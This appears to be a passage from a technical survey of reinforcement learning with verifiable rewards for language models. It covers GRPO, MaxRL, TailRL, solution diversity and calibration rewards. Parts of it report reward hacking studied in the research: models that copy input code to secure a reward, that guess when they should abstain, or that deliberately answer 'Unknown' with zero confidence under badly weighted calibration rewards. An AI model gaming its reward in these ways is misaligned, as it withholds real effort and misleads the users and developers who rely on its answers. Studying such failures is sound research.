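Suppose a model is asked how many handshakes there are when twelve people each shake hands once with everyone else. It writes eight solutions. One multiplies 12 by 11, halves the result because each handshake involves two people, and gets 66. Another adds 11 + 10 + … + 1 and also gets 66. Four leave out the halving and get 132, and the other two contain arithmetic errors.

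A program extracts the eight final answers, compares them with the key, and gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, as in the earlier example with two successes out of eight. The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions and lowers it for every token in the others.

This is crude, because the update also rewards a pointless detour in a correct solution and penalises the sound opening steps of a failed one. But sound steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so these errors tend to average out over many problems. (Lucky guesses earn the full reward too, and so does anything that slips past a faulty check.)

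DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had applied this loop directly to a pretrained model, with no written solutions to imitate, to produce R1-Zero. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By the end of 2025, leading models were solving nearly every AIME problem.

### Why imitation fits less well

Developers could instead collect written solutions and train on them with cross-entropy. But if the written solution halves a product, a model that tends to add 11 + 10 + … + 1 gets a high loss, even though its answer is right. A model that otherwise reproduces the written text but tends to end, wrongly, with 132 gets a low loss on every token except the last. Cross-entropy scores every token of the written solution, while the user cares about the result.

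Written solutions may also differ greatly from what the model would write. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) found that a small model gave experts' solutions much lower probability than its own, which can make the experts' solutions less effective as training examples.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study imitation in a simpler setting, where a model must find a path between two points in a network. They prove that, under a simplifying assumption about the model, a perfect imitator chooses each next step as often as it followed the same current point and target in the training paths. Training gives the model no information about which step to take for combinations that never occurred. In a block-stacking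 task, the fine-tuned model also learned some legal moves poorly because they were rare in the data.

They then prove that a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0, and no KL penalty, has the same loss at each step as fine-tuning on the model's own correct paths. RLVR is therefore also a kind of imitation, using examples the model generates itself. As the model improves, it finds correct paths that weren't in the original data and learns from those as well. These experiments used a single-layer network, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how much it matters in a large model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites mathematics experiments in which reinforcement learning preserved other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning.

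### Expected reward and log-likelihood

Let p be the probability that the model solves a given problem, summed over every route to the correct answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is p, so ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over the training problems. Pretraining suggests treating the correct answer as data and applying the log score to it, which would mean maximising the average of log p instead.

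*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, compares maximizing log-likelihood with maximizing expected reward. If p is the probability that the model solves a problem, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p. Log-likelihood therefore gives a weight of 2 to a problem that the model solves half the time and a weight of 100 to one that it solves 1% of the time, while expected reward gives both a weight of 1. Going from 1% to 2% raises log-likelihood as much as going from 50% to 100%, but it raises expected reward only a fiftieth as much.

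The connection between the objectives comes from a familiar series. Integrating 1/(1 − f) = 1 + f + f² + … gives −log(1 − f) = f + f²/2 + f³/3 + …. If f is the probability of failure, 1 − p, this becomes

$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \cdots$$

Each (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. The leading term is p − 1, which differs from p only by a constant, so ordinary reinforcement learning keeps that term and drops the rest. When p is 0.5, the leading term accounts for 0.5 of a total of 0.69. When p is 0.01, it accounts for only 0.99 of 4.6, so ordinary reinforcement learning drops most of the objective.

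The paper's method, MaxRL, recovers more of the series with a small change to the update. The basic policy gradient adds up ∇ log π over the successful samples and divides by the number of samples, N. MaxRL divides by the number of successes instead. At least one sample succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the average over the successes then points, on average, along the gradient of log p. The resulting weight on the gradient of p is

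$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p},$$

which corresponds exactly to the first N terms of the series. Extra samples normally just make the update less noisy, but here they also bring the objective closer to log-likelihood. The version used in practice subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by it. If one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of +7, compared with +2.65 under GRPO.

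| Weight on a problem | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Log-likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

The paper suggests that GRPO's extra weight on problems the model almost always solves may contribute to the loss of diversity when many training problems are easy.

Log-likelihood isn't always the better objective. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, it favours sampling from the true probabilities, although always answering A is right more often. The two objectives conflict less in mathematics, because the answer follows from the question, so a good enough model could maximise both by reaching p = 1 on every problem. The choice of objective still affects which problems a limited model learns, and how quickly.

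### How MaxRL performed

The first test of MaxRL was on image classification, where exact cross-entropy training is also possible. Starting from a low success rate, ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress, while MaxRL with enough samples closely matched cross-entropy training.

On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128. RLOO optimises plain expected reward. MaxRL with 16 samples also beat GRPO with 128. When the researchers trained a small language model on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at 50.

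The test closest to normal practice used Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when each model had one attempt per problem. Its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, was higher than both the original model's and the GRPO model's in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k, which is the basis for the paper's claim of up to 20 times better efficiency.

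That gain depends on a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt. Such a checker is realistic for formal proofs and some programming, but a student who asks for one answer gets only the single-attempt result. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and MaxRL handles only rewards of 1 and 0.

### Extending the idea to graded rewards

Some checks return more than pass or fail, such as how much faster a program runs. In September 2026, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1. For each threshold τ, they ask how likely the model is to score above it, then average the logarithms of those probabilities:

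$$J = \int_0^1 \log P(r > \tau)\, d\tau.$$

The logarithm gives more weight to thresholds that the model rarely passes. Without it, the integral would equal the expected reward. If the reward is always either 1 or 0, the model passes every threshold with the same probability p, so the formula reduces to log p.

The method, TailRL, divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that pass it. If three samples score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all three share the credit up to 0.2, the top two share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best sample gets all of it from 0.5 to 0.9. Their weights are 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, compared with 0.07, 0.17 and 0.30 under the basic policy gradient.

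In one experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to speed up C++ programs. The reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL produced wrong programs more often, but its average reward was 2.92, and the best of its 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times faster than the original.

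TailRL therefore achieved a higher average reward than GRPO and RLOO, even though both are designed to maximise average reward. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO got stuck on copying, which was safe but suboptimal. Once they had stopped generating anything else, they had no better programs to learn from.

On a task that involves clicking the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO did about equally well with one attempt. But TailRL needed 8 attempts with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 4 with a 7-billion-parameter model, to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024 attempts.

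### Does RLVR add ability or concentrate it?

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its average accuracy with one attempt per problem rises from 10% to 50%. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only one of the two.

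*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on several mathematics benchmarks. Models trained with RLVR did better when k was small, but the models they started from caught up and then overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. This suggests that RLVR mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already find, and loses some of the rarer ones.

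*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replied within months that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. When a solution counts only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, the trained models do better than the base models at every k. The objection is persuasive for a test like the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 6% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 64 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024.

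Guessing is a less convincing explanation for database queries, since a working query is much harder to write by luck. Yet when Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write queries with GRPO, its pass@16 fell from 75.0% to 67.7%. GRPO doesn't always lower pass@k, however. With a model specialised in mathematics, it lowered pass@64 on two years of the AIME but raised it on several easier tests.

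*The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current RLVR mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve. It also describes a counterargument that pass@k falls only in fields where the original model was already well trained, and that RLVR can add a lot elsewhere. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range can shrink or grow, depending on the stage of training.

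Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that RLVR "appears to construct from scratch". Its examples include features that respond to a standard phrase introducing the final answer, to headings that divide a solution into steps, and to the words "we can write". These look more like useful working habits than new mathematics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the gains come from changes in the output distribution, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same.

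*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes a team's decision that depended on this dispute. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the original model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the 10 that the original had missed. The team cancelled a planned longer run. The difference between 20 and 19 is too small to be meaningful, and even zero out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The report acknowledges the small sample and adds that the team hadn't tried ProRL, a longer recipe with more varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. ProRL's developers make stronger claims about new abilities.

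By 2026 it was more useful to ask when RLVR adds ability than whether it does. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls the general question ill-posed and proposes asking whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution and whether it has the basic skills that a solution combines. In its artificial tasks, reinforcement learning improved only models that already reached some complete solutions, and having the basic skills wasn't enough.

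This seems to be the best reading of the evidence so far. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so "beyond the base model" can only mean beyond what someone could find in a realistic number of attempts. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, the user has in practice gained an ability. MaxRL's results also suggest that verifiable rewards don't have to lower pass@k, since the same kind of check raised it under a different objective.

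### Why correct solutions become less varied

Halving the product and adding up the numbers both give 66, so both earn a reward of 1. Shifting probability from one method to the other doesn't change the expected reward, and a KL penalty would keep the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, so it is surprising that one of them tends to disappear.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* locates the cause in the path that training takes. If the model has a separate adjustable number for each outcome, the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

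$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where a is the advantage. When both outcomes are correct, their advantages are equal, and the more probable one pulls ahead because the model samples it more often. Suppose halving starts at 20%, adding at 10% and wrong solutions at 70%. By the time the model is right 90% of the time, the ratio of halving to adding has grown from 2:1 to about 5:1, and at 99% it is about 14:1.

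A model trained with a KL penalty would return to 2:1 if it reached its optimum, so the paper overstates the case by calling the collapse inevitable even with a penalty. Without a penalty, the drift still slows a lot as accuracy approaches 100%, because the advantages shrink.

Chance adds to the problem. Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated a model with two equally likely groups of correct answers. With unlimited samples the groups stayed in balance, but with 8 to 32 samples per update one became more likely than the other, and the gap was usually larger with fewer samples. They also ran 900 simulations with a KL penalty, some starting from unequal groups. In 92.4% of these, one group became so rare that an update would contain less than one example of it on average. A solution can't earn a reward unless the model samples it, and only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 updates.

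Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, describe the same problem as a selection bias. With eight samples, a solution with a probability of 10% has a 57% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of 1% has an 8% chance. They also prove that more probable solutions get larger boosts, but those boosts are proportional to the original probabilities. The boosts alone therefore leave the ratios between solutions unchanged, and the problem comes from the bias in which solutions the model finds.

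Wang and colleagues found that diversity keeps falling even after the model solves every training problem. Their basic policy gradient has no baseline, so training still raises the probability of each successful sample. GRPO's reward term would contribute no gradient at that point, because all the advantages would be zero.

### Testing the cures

One proposed fix, from *The Choice of Divergence*, is to put the reference model first in the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for dropping solutions that the reference model would write. In practice, the researchers save correct solutions from the original model and keep training on them with cross-entropy. They do this only for problems that the original model nearly always solved, and train on the rest without the penalty. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

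The table shows results for the Llama model that learned to write database queries. It was trained on Bird, and Spider tests it on unfamiliar databases. "One answer" means the model picks the most likely token at every step.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
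| Policy first (the usual order) | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Reference first | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Reversing the order made almost no difference on Bird. It helped on Spider and helped more on mathematics, which the training didn't cover. The average pass@k on mathematics was 60.4% before training, 48.5% with the usual penalty and 61.0% with the reference model first. The main benefit seems to be that the model forgets less. Restricting the penalty to easy problems may also account for some of the improvement. When Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the penalty to every problem, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model's, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

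Inverse-probability scaling divides each reward by the fraction of the group's samples that reached the same outcome. If six of eight samples reach one correct outcome and two reach another, their rewards become 1.33 and 4. Each outcome then receives the same total reward, so common outcomes have no advantage. On three tasks with many valid hypotheses, this raised the share of valid hypotheses the model found from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. It also increased the number of distinct high-scoring molecules found in a drug-discovery test.

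The paper doesn't test its method on mathematics. Every correct solution to the handshake problem has the same final answer, so if the outcome is the answer, the method scales all their rewards equally and doesn't protect the rarer route. Developers would first need a way to tell when two solutions take different routes. The paper's small experiment points to this limit, since the model kept both outcomes but only a few of the paths to each.

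Li, Galhotra and Cardie use replay instead. Before training, they draw 128 solutions to each problem from the original model and keep up to three correct ones that differ most in meaning. During training, they apply cross-entropy to a saved solution only if it has become less likely than at the start. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 41.2% with one attempt and 61.1% with eight, compared with 37.9% and 60.2% for GRPO. About half of the single-attempt gain comes from a test with only 40 problems. The method also recovered roughly 40% of the diversity of meaning that GRPO had lost. Always replaying the saved solutions preserved more diversity but lost most of the accuracy gain.

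They also tested the reversed penalty on their models. With eight attempts, the larger model trained with this penalty scored 58.1%, lower than with GRPO or without training, although it kept a little more diversity than with GRPO. The fix from *The Choice of Divergence* may therefore work only for some models and tasks.

A bonus for unlikely text is simpler, but it rewards unlikely mistakes along with unlikely solutions. Gai and colleagues found that such a bonus helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, and hurt on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with fewer. They propose giving the bonus only to correct solutions. If γ is the size of the bonus and β the strength of the KL penalty, the optimum gives each correct solution a probability proportional to

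$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}.$$

Setting γ = β makes all correct solutions equally likely, as MARA does for good answers in open-ended writing. The full method also discourages unlikely mistakes. It improved accuracy by up to 6.7% on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with gains both for one attempt and for several.

How much variety in a model's solutions is worth preserving depends on how the model will be used or trained next. A user who wants one answer to the handshake problem loses nothing if the model always halves the product. Variety helps when a checker can select from several attempts, and when training will continue on harder problems for which the model's usual method fails.

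### Problems that no sample solves

If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 98.4% chance of containing no success. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from such a group. MaxRL would give a success on this problem a very large weight, but that has no effect when the group contains no success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning provide no signal.

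More samples help, but each success in this example takes about a thousand attempts. Developers can also choose problems better suited to the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that, with the same sampling budget, training on problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results in all three of its model settings. A curriculum also changes the problems as the model improves, so that a problem too hard at the start may become solvable later.

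Partial credit can give a model a training signal before its first full success. Ramasubramanian and colleagues gave maze solvers some reward for getting close to the goal and more for reaching it by a shorter path. Some of their models initially found a shortest path only 0.01% of the time, or about once in every 625 groups of 16 attempts. Starting from these models, GRPO and RLOO didn't learn reliably even with partial credit, but TailRL did. The methods performed similarly when the starting model was better.

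If the original model fails all 128 attempts, replay has nothing to save. Written solutions can fill this gap, despite their drawbacks as a main source of training. In *Primitives and Paths*, supervised examples of how to combine basic skills gave the model its first complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

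## Rewarding an answer together with its stated confidence

Under a verifiable reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with any chance of being right therefore gets a higher expected reward by guessing, and its user can't tell the guess from a well-founded answer. Developers can change this by also scoring how sure the model says it is. They have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules give the model a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose.

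### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

Pretrained models state false facts fluently before any reward encourages them to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows that this would happen even if the training data contained no errors. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears in many texts, but an obscure person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all, and the model can't infer it because no pattern connects names with dates.

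"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will encounter a fact missing from its training data. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model imitates how often people give a date, and people who write down a birthday usually know it, so the model gives a date even for an unfamiliar name and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

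For birthdays, the exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often texts to which the model assigns a fairly high probability appear in its output and in the data. With s = 0.2 and N = 100 million, the bound is 18% minus δ. Cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, because if the two frequencies differed, rescaling the probabilities of those texts would lower the loss.

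A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ because people don't write like that. Later training can therefore remove these errors by making "I don't know" more frequent in the model's answers than in its training texts. The model's probabilities then match the texts less well, but it can still state accurately how likely its answers are to be right.

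### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to remove the errors partly because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded each answer as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a model that guesses a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it gets nothing if it says it doesn't know.

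Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. In RLVR the influence is direct, since the grade is the reward.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined only 1%. o4-mini therefore scores higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

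Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the later version corrects.) A model that is 60% confident should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, while a model that is 80% confident should answer, because its average score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

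Applying these penalties to the two OpenAI models' existing answers reverses their order.

| Average score on SimpleQA | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither model was told about the penalty before it answered, and a model that was told might abstain more. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, tests this on four leading models from late 2025. When the question stated a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

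The experiment also tested a safeguard in which the model writes two answers and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. This lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each error, it raised all four models' scores. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well when told the penalty must still infer how serious an error would be in an ordinary conversation.

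A fixed threshold also gives the user little information. An answer under t = 0.75 shows only that the model thought it had a better than 75% chance of being right, and an abstention could mean 74% confidence or none. If the model states its confidence, users can apply their own thresholds.

### A reward for both the answer and the confidence

Let c be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the model's stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with the reward

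$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

which is the usual verifiable reward minus a Brier loss. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as shown earlier, so the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

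For any answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table applies this to the earlier question, where answer A is right with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2.

| Answer and stated confidence | Expected verifiable reward | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
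| A, 50% | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| A, 90% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| A, 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the obvious worry about adding a Brier loss, that a model can get a perfect Brier score by writing an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. RLCR gives this a reward of 0, and an honest attempt never has a lower expected reward.

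The Brier term changes how much the model gains from improving on different problems. The slope of p² is 2p, so for a problem that the model solves half the time, the gain from a small improvement is the same as under plain RLVR. For a problem that it solves 1% of the time, the gain is a fiftieth of what it would be under plain RLVR, while maximising log-likelihood would make it 100 times as large. RLCR therefore gives the model little incentive to improve on the hardest problems, at least while it states its low chances accurately.

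### How RLCR performed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and the model must combine facts from two of them. The researchers removed one of those two paragraphs in a third of the training examples and both in another third, so the model often lacked facts it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The training used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. That division would have pushed the confidences towards 0 and 1, as it did in event forecasting.

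The table compares RLCR with plain RLVR and with a second model of the same size, trained to estimate whether the RLVR model's answers are right. The last two columns are averages over six datasets that the training didn't cover, including trivia, mathematics and science questions.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
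| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The RLVR model's calibration error of 0.37 is what we'd expect from a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Almost all of its stated confidences were above 90%.

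A model could also remove most of this error by saying "63%" every time. Its Brier score would be 0.23, compared with 0.21 for RLCR, so most of RLCR's improvement came from learning the right average confidence, and the rest came from telling correct answers from wrong ones. If we pick one of the RLCR model's correct answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the correct one has the higher confidence 69% of the time (a measure called AUROC). For the RLVR model the figure is 50%, no better than chance.

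Results on mathematics were similar. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, the RLCR model had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR. The separate classifier also had a calibration error of 0.10, but it requires running two large models. On five unfamiliar datasets, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy also fell from 52.5% to 50.9%.

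The mathematics model's analyses of its own uncertainty tended to be generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a version on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This version had the lowest calibration error on mathematics (0.08) and on unfamiliar tasks (0.18), but its accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

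The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, an RLCR model prompted to skip the analysis had a calibration error of 0.09, while an RLVR model prompted to write one had an error of 0.34. RLCR also worked on two other models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, where it reduced the HotpotQA error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Calibration on unfamiliar tasks is still poor in absolute terms, and the averages hide large differences between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the RLVR model, which usually reports confidence near 100%, happened to look well calibrated.

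Damani and colleagues also tested a single-threshold reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The resulting model had a calibration error of 0.31, slightly better than RLVR. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they told the model never to abstain and asked it for a confidence, which it had never learned to give. But the result supports the point that training on one threshold doesn't teach a model to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%.

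### When a wrong answer pays better

RLCR's guarantee depends on the weight of the Brier term. If a developer cares a lot about calibration and doubles it, the reward becomes c − 2(q − c)². It still favours honest confidence for any given answer, since doubling a proper score leaves it proper. But the expected reward for an honest answer is now

$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p,$$

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model should give up on every question that it expects to get wrong more often than right. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The table shows the expected reward for an honest answer under three versions.

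| Chance of being right | Brier term with weight 1 | Brier term with weight 2 | Log score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the log score, a model does better by giving up whenever its chance of answering correctly is below about 65%. Log scores suit pretraining because the model cannot choose the text it is scored on, but here it chooses its own answer and can pick one whose correctness is easy to predict.

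The extreme case is a reward with no term for correctness. When Damani and colleagues trained an RLVR model on the Brier score alone, it soon wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, so that it couldn't influence the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. This is workable for a model that already answers well, but the model's confidences hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53).

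Damani and colleagues also tested whether adding the log score to the correctness reward leads to hacking. It did in an artificial task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution and could answer "−1" with zero confidence if unsure. The model gave that answer almost every time. On HotpotQA, the log score lowered accuracy only to 59.5%, and they found no sign of hacking.

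Tan and colleagues found it on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards on two sets of math problems and on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, then measured accuracy at different levels of difficulty.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 41.9% | 32.3% | 21.0% |
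| Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 51.1% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier, weight 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 9.6% |
| Log, weight 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 2.0% |
| Log, weight 0.19 | 53.3% | 42.6% | 31.4% | 20.9% |

On DeepMath, doubling the Brier term made the model's accuracy collapse, although the model could solve about half the problems when trained on correctness alone. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy was lower than with correctness-only training by 16% in relative terms on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, as we'd expect if the model were not trying to solve questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

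It is harder to explain why the model didn't give up on BigMath's hard problems under the doubled Brier term, since it solves only about a third of them. One possible reason is how training begins. A model that always claims certainty has an expected reward of 3p − 2 under the doubled term, which is negative when it is right less than two-thirds of the time. On DeepMath, giving up on everything would then immediately raise the reward. On BigMath, answering is more worthwhile because the model nearly always solves many of the problems, so it would have to learn separately to give up on the hard ones. This doesn't explain why the damage on the modified HotpotQA was only partial, and Tan and colleagues leave open when exactly hacking occurs.

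An answer of "Unknown" with zero confidence resembles the abstention that Kalai and colleagues want to encourage, and a developer might prefer a model that abstains below 50% confidence. But a user who gets "Unknown" loses an answer that might, for example, have had a 40% chance of being right, and that the model could have given with a stated confidence of 40%. During training, a model that answers "Unknown" also stops producing the occasional correct solutions it could learn from.

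### Which rewards are safe

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues characterised the rewards that avoid this fault. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If both functions are smooth, honest confidence and the best available answer are optimal exactly when

$$f'(q) \ge 0, \qquad g'(q) = -\frac{q}{1-q}\,f'(q), \qquad f(0) \ge g(0).$$

The equation makes the reward proper, and the condition on f′ means that a correct answer never earns less when stated with more confidence. If f′ is always positive, reporting any dishonest confidence lowers the expected reward. The comparison at zero confidence rules out hacking by requiring that an answer stated with zero confidence earn at least as much when it is right as when it is wrong.

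Checking zero confidence is enough because the expected reward is convex. Let G(p) be the expected reward for an honest answer that is right with probability p. The slope of G at p is f(p) − g(p), the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong at that confidence. Since G is convex, its slope never decreases. If the slope isn't negative at p = 0, it isn't negative anywhere, so an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward.

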